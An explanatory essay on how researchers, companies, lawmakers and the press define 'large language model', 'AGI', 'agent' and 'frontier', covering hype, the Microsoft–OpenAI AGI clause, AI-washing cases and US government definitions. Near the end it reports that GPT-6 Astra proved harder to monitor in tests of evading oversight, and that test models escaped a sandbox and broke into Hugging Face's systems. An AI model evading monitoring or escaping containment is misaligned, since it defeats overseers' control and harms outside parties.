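# What "large language model" means to researchers, companies, lawmakers, the press and the public, and how hype shapes news about AI

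## What researchers mean by "large language model"

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers make one by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on LLMs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the term has spread from computer science to company announcements, news reports and political hearings, where people often use it to mean artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole.

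The meaning of "large language model" has loosened as the term spread beyond research. When two people disagree about what "an LLM" can do, one may be thinking of the trained network and the other of a product with web search, stored files and pages of hidden instructions. Researchers used the term first, but they do not agree on its meaning either. In the position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, the machine-learning researchers Rogers and Luccioni (2024) complained that their field had no working definition of its main object of study.

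### The textbook definition

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, distinguishes two senses of "language model". One is the assistant that holds conversations and carries out tasks. The other, more technical sense is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far.

Their example starts from the words "So long and thanks for". The model returns a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your", and in this simplified picture the last 0.08 goes to "that". To produce text, a program has to pick one of these words. It can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and take "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and "your" if it is between 0.77 and 0.92. If the draw is 0.31, the program adds "all" and runs the model again on the longer string. The model now returns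 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your" and 0.04 for "our". The program draws again and repeats the process until the text ends.

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a longer stretch. The chance that "all the" follows the opening words is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general,

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a word given everything before it. A model that scores next words can therefore score whole sentences too, and definitions in the literature mention sometimes one and sometimes the other.

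Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

The psychologist Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the model supplies a distribution, and a reply on a screen is one sample drawn at random from it, under settings that somebody chose. The same question may therefore get a different reply a minute later, so one striking screenshot is weak evidence of what a model usually produces.

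### From word counts to ChatGPT

The technical definition doesn't require a neural network. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already studying prediction by having people guess a text letter by letter. Jurafsky and Martin credit the term "language model" to Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM, in work from 1975 to 1985. Those models counted n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. If "thanks for" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "all" comes next 440 times, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after those two words. A speech recogniser can use such counts to pick the more likely of two sentences that sound the same.

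The adjective "large" came with the web. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described a Google system that trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and produced models with up to 300 billion n-grams, or short strings of words. A patent application under the same title (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008) describes the model as a collection of n-grams, each stored with its relative frequency in the text and a corresponding shorter n-gram to fall back on. When a five-word string never occurs in the training text, the program looks up a four-word string instead, then a three-word one. The 2007 paper called its version of this method "Stupid Backoff". Translation software used such models to compare how natural candidate wordings were, and translation researchers were still using "large language models" in this sense in 2014.

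The current sense of the term developed around the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, but accounts differ on when it took hold. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024), a survey, traces it to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, whose versions ran from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2023) says researchers coined the term to distinguish the bigger pretrained models from the smaller ones. It also cites a cutoff of 10 billion parameters. By that cutoff, the first LLM is Google's T5, from 2019, the next is OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-2 doesn't qualify. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London counts both GPT-2 and Google's BERT, from 2018, as LLMs. The first large language model dates from 2007, 2018 or 2019, depending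 on the definition.

People also began to use the models differently. Before 2019, a researcher who wanted software to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable would collect labelled examples and train a classifier just for that task. The alternative is prompting, which means writing the task out as text and letting the model continue it. Jurafsky and Martin date prompting to the GPT-2 work, and GPT-3 extended it to many tasks without further training. ChatGPT then introduced prompting to the public, and within months Shanahan remarked that it had become commonplace to use "large language model" for both the underlying model and the assistant built around it.

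### How large is large?

Researchers differ by a factor of about a thousand on how many parameters make a language model "large". *Large Language Models and Games* counts models with a few hundred million parameters or more. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the usual threshold as one billion, and *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) cites a definition that requires hundreds of billions. The same paper notes that researchers disagree about BERT, which some exclude regardless of size because it is mainly used to analyse text rather than write it.

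*LLMs4All* (2025) instead defines "large" partly by the scale at which emergent abilities, those that smaller models lack, appear. Including these abilities in the definition is risky because whether they exist in the sense people usually intend is a disputed question of fact. If an LLM is by definition a model that has them, the statement "LLMs have emergent abilities" cannot be false.

Rogers and Luccioni judge a language model's size by the amount of text used to train it instead of its number of parameters. Under their definition, an LLM models text and can generate it from a given context. Its developers have pretrained it on a large quantity of text, at least about 1 billion tokens for English. People also use it for transfer learning, which means reusing it for other tasks on the assumption that what it encodes will carry over. The table applies this definition to six systems.

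| System | LLM? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | It predicts missing words, so it can generate text, though clumsily; it had 3.3 billion tokens of training text, and people adapt it to many tasks |
| An n-gram model built from Google Books | Yes | The collection of text is big enough, and the definition does not require a neural network |
| word2vec (2013) | No | It yields a list of numbers for each word and generates no text, despite more than 100 billion tokens of training data |
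| tinyBERT | Yes | It is a much smaller imitation of BERT with the same training text behind it |
| GPT-4 with image input | Yes | It accepts pictures but its output includes text |
| An image generator | No | It turns a written description into a picture and outputs no text |

The last verdict is an inference. Rogers and Luccioni present text-to-image models as a puzzle, then accept multimodal models (those that handle more than one kind of data) "as long as they output text". Because their definition also allows text in the form of pixels, an image generator that draws legible shop signs is closer to qualifying than one might expect.

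TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, shows why they preferred to define LLMs by the amount of training data rather than the number of parameters. Engineers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. If an LLM needed a minimum number of parameters, a compressed model could stop qualifying while giving nearly the same answers as before.

It is harder to accept that n-gram models are LLMs. The translation models of 2007 were trained on about two thousand times the minimum number of tokens, and some 600 times as much text as BERT. But an n-gram model is a table of word counts, which nobody prompts or fine-tunes for a new task. Using one for both translation and speech recognition is reuse only in a weak sense, and Rogers and Luccioni count n-gram models as LLMs because of the size of their training text, without discussing this question of reuse. Their threshold also does little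 to distinguish among newer systems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times the minimum.

They call the threshold "necessarily arbitrary" and say it may need changing for other languages. They also say it isn't "feasible to impose a single definition" on all the subfields that already use the term. Instead, they ask that each paper state or cite the definition it uses.

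### The model, the chatbot and the agent

Using "large language model" for both a component and everything that engineers build around it causes more confusion than the question of size.

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines an LLM, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Shanahan calls this the "bare-bones" model, and it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it assigns a high probability to "Neil". It has no built-in way to take turns with a user, and straight after pretraining it is a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a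 six-year-old. That response is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation of the text because lists of such requests exist.

Developers close the gap partly with more training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they train it on pairs of responses, one marked as better, so that the better kind becomes more probable. They also train newer models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lin explains that instruction tuning and preference alignment change the same numbers that encode what the model learned from its original text, and warns against picturing the added training as a removable filter on top of a neutral core.

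The rest of the chatbot is ordinary software. In the simple design that Shanahan describes, a program places a hidden passage before the user's question. The passage introduces a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable AI agent and includes a couple of sample questions with good answers, which makes another good answer the likely continuation. Commercial products use a longer version called the system prompt. Jurafsky and Martin say the one for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. As in the textbook example, the program then draws a token, adds it to the text and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces a special marker that ends the response.

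Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as an LLM that can act by calling other programs. They illustrate this with a question about which device, besides the Apple Remote, can control the software that Apple originally made the remote for. The model generates a search command, and the surrounding program runs the search and pastes the result into the text. That result identifies the software as Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no matching page and returns a list of similar titles. The model then generates a search for "Front Row (software)", and that page contains the answer, which is the function keys on a keyboard. The network only predicted tokens at every step, and other software carried out the commands that some of those tokens formed.

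Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that calling the system a next-token predictor is correct but stops at an arbitrary level of description. A reductionist could go lower and call it a number cruncher, and any reason to prefer "token predictor" to "number cruncher" is also a reason to move up another level. Some readers took Shanahan's 2022 paper as an example of the reductive view, which he disowns in a 2024 note. His concern was when words such as "belief" are apt. He thinks they need fewer caveats as engineers add vision, then tools, then a robot body that can check whether a pot is full of water.

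Even if that argument stays open, readers can still use the distinction to ask which layer a finding concerns. The score of an agent that used a search engine does not measure the model alone, and a failure of the bare model may not occur in the product. Published research is often careless about this. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, the linguist Milička (2024) found academics using "ChatGPT" for the default character that users meet on the website, for the whole apparatus behind that character, and for the underlying model alone. He also argues that the common phrase "large language models cannot" means only that the researchers failed to find a way to set up the model so that it could.

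### A name that no longer fits

Some researchers object to the word "language". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) that LLMs "have little to do with language" and that the name is "just historical". Tokens can also stand for patches of an image, slices of sound, molecules or choices of action, and the same kind of model can process the sequence. He suggested "Autoregressive Transformers or something", where "autoregressive" means that each output becomes part of the next input.

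Earlier multimodal systems attached an image module to an existing language model. According to *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025), the strongest model families of 2025 and 2026 instead use one network trained from the start on text, images, documents, audio and video. Some models also produce pictures or sound. Others, not yet common among general assistants, treat actions as another kind of data and predict what a machine will observe next while choosing what it should do. A model that output only actions would not meet Rogers and Luccioni's definition, even if its design closely resembled GPT-4's. Even for models that write text, the token count in their definition covers only part of the training material. They point out that a transcript has the same length whether the voice speaks over a blank screen or a filmed scene.

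Milička objects on different grounds, arguing that large language models were never models of language because developers fit them to texts, which record much besides language. "New York" appears in print more often than "Dayton, Ohio" because more people live there, although the two are equally grammatical. A model trained on print learns the fact about population along with the grammar. He would prefer "cognitive models" but still writes "language model" because the name has stuck. Names for models that take in pictures are even less settled, and the machine-learning blogger jbohnslav wrote that "no one can agree on what to call them".

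The most successful replacement is "foundation model", which Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "language model" as "simply too narrow", and "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these systems are unfinished and need adapting before use. The term covers models of images or proteins that no one would call language models, and it sets no minimum size.

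Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier model" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. To identify candidates, they suggested starting with models whose training took more than some very large amount of computing power. Rogers and Luccioni note that the phrase "sufficiently dangerous" is vague, which Anderljung and colleagues conceded. A model can also stop being a frontier model without changing, when a stronger one appears. The term's scope has since broadened, much as that of "LLM" did. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold for parameters or computing power, and its definition of frontier AI includes both the models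 and the agents and robots that developers build on them. Legislators have since written versions of these terms into law, with their own thresholds.

### Hype, underclaiming and the date of a claim

Assessing a statement requires knowing what object it refers to and how it presents that object. Four terms are useful for describing the presentation.

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that emphasises some features and leaves out others. One newspaper can cover a chatbot as a business success and another as a problem for schools, and both stories may be accurate. Anthropomorphism is describing a non-human thing as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. It is often harmless. Shanahan gives the example of saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, which nobody takes literally. People more easily take such descriptions literally when they are about a fluent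 chatbot.

Hype is presenting what a technology does or will do, good or bad, as greater or more certain than the evidence at the time supports. Predictions of catastrophe can be hype, and so can sales pitches. Underclaiming is presenting what a technology does or will do as less than the evidence at the time supports. The word comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), which applies it to scholarly writing that makes the best current systems look weaker than they are. Bowman suspected that some colleagues did this to discourage harmful uses, and he expected it to backfire because a company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to critics who say it doesn't.

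Both definitions contain the phrase "at the time", and one of Bowman's cases shows why it matters. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that small automatic additions to a reading test could fool the leading programs without fooling people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests, making about half as many errors on the altered one. Yet a 2020 article cited the 2017 result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". The citation would have been fair in 2017. Bowman takes the newer scores from a paper also from 2020, so the article may have generalised about systems it had no results for, rather than ignored results already in print.

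Researchers quite often rely on old results in this way. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models and found none that examined a model released after summer 2019. Half looked only at BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, got 96% right.

Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on whether it later came true. In 2018 a team of researchers announced that their machine translation had reached parity with humans. Bowman calls this a clear case of hype, because follow-up studies showed that the result fell far short of what most people would understand by human-level translation. Eight years later, Jurafsky and Martin write that machine translations are sometimes as good as those of professionals, or better. But a hospital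 deciding in 2018 whether to dismiss its interpreters had only the evidence of that time, which did not support the announcement. It would be just as misleading to cite the episode today as proof that machines cannot translate. A fair account has to give both facts with their dates. Likewise, a careful forecast based on good evidence does not become hype because it turns out to be wrong.

This test is harder to apply to people inside AI companies, who may have seen unpublished results. A statement that looks reckless to outsiders could rest on those results. Readers can judge only the evidence the speaker has shared, so they may need to reconsider calling the statement hype once the results are published.

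## How companies use the terms

Company documents define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in several ways, and for almost seven years the definition affected who could use OpenAI's technology and who was paid for it. "Agent", "reasoning" and "frontier" appear mostly in product launches, where no contract defines them.

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A program that only answered questions might meet this second definition without being able to do anyone's job.

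The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years.

In *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) criticise the economic definition because some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and because the law might stop a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. They therefore judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Their scheme grades performance from "Emerging" (Level 1) to "Superhuman" (Level 5) and separates narrow systems from general ones. Above Level 1, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as literate adults for English writing.

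*Levels of AGI* (2023) places ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI", roughly level with an unskilled person or somewhat better. It suggests that "Competent AGI", which requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, best matches most earlier definitions. It matches the definition in OpenAI's charter to "Virtuoso AGI", at the 99th percentile. A system could therefore be AGI in the sense most researchers had used and still be two levels short of OpenAI's definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five degrees of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes.

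Google DeepMind has since proposed a different measure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. AI systems would take the same tests as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the results would show what share of the sample each system beats. For specialist work, this comparison is easier than the one from 2023, since most people who finished school have never written a program. It is harder in another respect, because a high score in nine faculties does not hide a low score in the tenth.

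They would also test the whole product, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone. They concede that, awkwardly, a model's measured intelligence would then depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

### What AGI was worth to Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the history of a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI comes almost word for word from OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just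 revealed*.

That wording gave the two companies no test to apply. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added one, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on whether the systems must actually earn the profits. The passage Willison quotes requires systems with "the ability to generate" them, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes systems that need to generate them. If the ability is enough, OpenAI could reach AGI while still losing money, and someone would have to judge how much its systems could earn.

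A profit target is an odd way to describe intelligence, but in the contract it was clearly meant to stop OpenAI from cancelling Microsoft's rights before its investors had been paid. Evidence from the Musk trial suggests that point was far away. California Insider reports that a Microsoft board memo from January 2023 put the company's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The target was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that doubles a sum in about four years. If the AGI condition was tied to what investors were owed, the profit required for AGI would have risen every year even if the technology stayed the same.

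In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement by Microsoft (2025) did not define AGI or name the panel's members, although much depended on the panel's decision. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced a further amendment that replaced most of those terms.

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms since April 2026 |
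|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Developer access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | Any product on any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
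| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The October terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). The revenue share was only part of that figure, which covers all their commercial arrangements. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the clause is no longer in effect.

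The heads of both companies had been dismissive of the term before they signed the October deal. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder. In February, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That view is reasonable, but it makes the date of AGI a poor basis for a contract.

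OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

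Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel and could have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. In September 2026, a declaration had no such effect. The evidence at the launch was substantial, since Astra had helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers and set records on several scientific tests. But none of the results Fried reports compares Astra with people across most economically valuable work, which is the comparison the charter requires. By OpenAI's own definition, Brockman's statement went further than the evidence he presented, though as a remark about an "era" it is too vague to be wrong.

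Outsiders can also interpret a contract as depending on AGI. Early in 2026 The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI might depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or listing on the stock market. Reuters said in a story carried by The Standard that it could not verify this. GeekWire found that Amazon's filings name a stock-market listing as one trigger, but the definition of the other is blacked out. The website Mentat quotes Altman's denial: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But the report described a payment that AGI would trigger, not a deal it would end, so his denial doesn't explain the blacked-out definition.

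### "Agent", "reasoning" and "frontier"

In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a scale for tracking AI progress, which started with chatbots, moved up through "reasoners" and "agents", and ended with systems able to do the work of a whole organisation. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was on the scale. "Reasoner" and "agent" have since become ordinary product descriptions.

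An agent, in everyday English, is someone who acts for another person and can be held to account for it, such as an estate agent. An AI agent is a model connected to software that carries out its commands. In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, explains that it uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would, so developers don't need to build a special connection to each one. Astra acts for its user, as an agent does, but it fits the accountability part of the definition badly, because if it books the wrong court, the customer or OpenAI has to put it right. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's research vice-president, defended Astra on the basis of its training and told reporters that the company had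 taken particular care to teach it to stay within what the user intended.

A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. It still generates one token at a time, but it spends more computation on the problem. Google DeepMind's researchers differ on what to call this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put "reasoning" and "thinking" in quotation marks when they refer to the technique. Burnell and colleagues use "reasoning" without quotation marks, and define it as drawing valid conclusions and making inferences by applying logical principles. Their scheme concerns what a system accomplishes, not how. This is the best defence of the product label, because a model that reliably reaches valid conclusions on new problems is reasoning in this sense.

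The defence doesn't cover everything the word suggests. A customer who reads the working may take it for a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, but a definition based on results doesn't guarantee that. This matters to OpenAI, which reads chains of thought to check what its models are doing. The company reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need.

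"Frontier" has moved furthest from its research meaning. Anderljung and colleagues used it for models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft called OpenAI a "frontier model partner", which conveys high rank but not danger. OpenAI also sells a platform called Frontier, on which businesses build and manage agents. The product name sets no threshold that a buyer could check. Companies can fairly say that they still use the older sense in their safety rules. OpenAI's Astra is a frontier model in both senses. OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

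### False claims to use AI

A company's claim that its software does a job, when people are secretly doing it, is easier to check than a claim that the software "reasons". US regulators call false claims of the first kind "AI washing". Their cases are the best-documented evidence of false labelling because investigators can demand internal records and compare them with the advertising.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, brought one of its first cases over false claims about AI in March 2024, against the investment adviser Delphia. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC found that Delphia did not have this capability, and the firm paid a $225,000 penalty.

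In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, whose Presto Voice product takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had presented the technology as its own when the units in commercial use ran on another company's speech recognition. After it introduced its own version, Presto said the product removed the need for staff to take orders, but the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations but imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

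The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, finalised an order against DoNotPay in February 2025. DoNotPay had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop making such comparisons without evidence. The service did use AI, so the case was about exaggerated ability, whereas Delphia had claimed a capability it did not have.

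All three companies settled, so no court tested the findings. The cases also do not show how common false labelling is, since regulators choose which companies to pursue. They are better evidence of what companies said than of what customers believed, because the FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer without proving how many people it misled. Evidence about the larger companies' language has the same limit. A launch transcript records that Brockman said "AGI", but only research on readers could establish what they took him to mean.

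Enforcement also works best against precise claims. A regulator can show that "no staff needed" is false if staff are taking the orders. US law generally tolerates vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, and AGI has so many definitions that a regulator has little to test a claim against. A company therefore runs less legal risk by keeping its claims vague than by stating a figure.

### Warnings and admissions

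Companies also publish unflattering information about their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After judging that Astra's hacking ability might be critical, OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests. It also described the decline in its ability to monitor Astra as serious.

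Some warnings can also serve as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable. Advertising is a plausible motive for disclosing the hacking ability, which security firms would pay for. It is a less plausible motive for the delay, which postponed sales, and hardly plausible for the admission about monitoring, which gives business customers a reason to hesitate before letting Astra act unsupervised.

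OpenAI has also toned down some of its broadest language. The 2018 charter used "AGI" 12 times, and the principles Altman published in April 2026 emphasize it far less, according to index.vn. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles as more political and more focused on the present. Brockman announced the AGI era less than five months after they were published.

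## How laws and government documents define the terms

Legislators have to define their terms more carefully than OpenAI's president, who could announce an "AGI era" without settling what counts as AGI. A legal definition decides which companies must publish safety plans, submit to inspections or risk fines. Among the rules that cover the models behind products like ChatGPT, EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model", US federal purchasing rules use "LLM" and California law uses "frontier model".

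### Researchers and policy documents in 2019

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) examined whether AI researchers and policy documents meant the same thing by "artificial intelligence". It sorted definitions using a scheme from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they measure a machine against people or against an ideal of correctness, and by whether they concern how the machine thinks or only how it behaves.

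A program that plans car journeys shows how the four kinds of definition differ. It is AI under a human-thinking definition if it works out the route as a driver would, perhaps by recalling landmarks. A human-behaviour definition requires only that its directions resemble a good driver's, whatever the method. An ideal-thinking definition requires it to follow sound rules of inference, such as logic or statistics. An ideal-behaviour definition requires it to reliably find the fastest route, even one no driver would think of.

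In a May 2019 survey of 98 researchers, 93% said Apple's Siri was AI, 80% said the same of automated licence-plate readers and 74% of software that compares a suspect's picture with jail booking photos. Only 60% said the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner was AI, 11% said infrared cameras were and none said binoculars were. Eighteen chose to write their own definition of AI, and 72% of those definitions were of the ideal type. In July, 86 researchers chose from prepared options instead; 65% picked an ideal-type example as their favourite, and 66% considered an ideal-type characteristic the most important.

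Krafft and colleagues examined 40 policy documents from an international inventory of AI guidelines published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen of them (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the other 25, 57% compared AI to human thought or behaviour. A committee of the UK House of Commons, for example, described software that would "simulate elements of human behaviour".

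The gap is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 72% represents 13 people. The two coders who classified the researchers' definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them and settled the rest by discussion. For the policy documents, at least two of three coders agreed in 95% of cases, but with four categories, that would happen about 63% of the time if they all chose at random. In the July survey, half the options were of the ideal type, so 65% is a moderate preference, and about a third of researchers preferred a comparison with humans. When Krafft and colleagues repeated the surveys with 108 and 44 researchers reached through social media and personal contacts, the definitions these researchers wrote again favoured the ideal type.

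The label "policy documents" is also loose, since the 40 documents include texts from companies such as Microsoft and from research and campaign groups, as well as from governments. The paper's example of an ideal-behaviour definition comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive, while its example of a human-behaviour definition comes from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. To check their coding, Krafft and colleagues counted the word "human", which appeared in 28% of researchers' definitions and 62% of the documents'. But a definition can mention humans without comparing AI to them. The definition they recommend to lawmakers, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "human-defined objectives" and would count as human-like on this test.

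Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions comparing AI with humans would turn regulators' attention to hypothetical machines and away from software already in use. An earlier study in Seattle gives this concern some support, since city employees there did not regard licence-plate readers or booking-photo software as AI, although most researchers did. Krafft and colleagues did not test whether documents with such definitions made different recommendations. These definitions can also include everyday software. A licence-plate reader is AI under the Turing Institute's definition, because reading a number plate requires intelligence when a person does it.

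The surveys predate ChatGPT by more than three years. In 2019 it was reasonable to say that a comparison with human conversation or reasoning mostly described future systems, but today it describes products on sale. The newer legal definitions of "LLM", "general-purpose AI model" and "frontier model" refer instead to training data, outputs, tasks and computing power.

### How the US government defines "AI" and "LLM"

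US agencies still use an older definition of AI, from a 2019 defence act. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, quotes its five alternatives, which include a system "designed to think or act like a human" and one "designed to act rationally". Schuett considers the definition heavily influenced by Russell and Norvig, whose scheme sorts competing definitions of AI. The act instead lists human and ideal versions together, and a system can qualify by meeting any of them.

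The main federal text defining "LLM" is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It restricts which models agencies may buy, and it defines an LLM as a generative AI model trained on "vast, diverse datasets" that let it "generate natural-language responses to user prompts". Unlike Rogers and Luccioni's definition, this one sets no minimum amount of training text and does not require that people reuse the model for other tasks.

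The order's definition describes something closer to a chatbot than to Shanahan's bare model, because it requires responses to prompts. Vendors can also meet part of the order's requirements by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt", which is part of the product, not the trained network. This makes sense for an agency, which is buying a product that answers questions. But if two products use the same network with different system prompts, one could comply while the other fails.

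The mismatch between the order's purpose and its scope is harder to defend. Two of the order's three examples of ideological bias in AI models are complaints about images. One is that a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, and the other is that a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements. But a system that generates only images gives no natural-language responses, so it is not an LLM under the order.

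The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Vought (2025), repeats the order's definition word for word and applies it to any LLM an agency procures, for any use. Agencies must also ask about LLMs inside other software they buy. They should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request for image, voice and multimodal tools. The guidance exempts national security systems and does not require agencies to apply it to models under free, open-source licences. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

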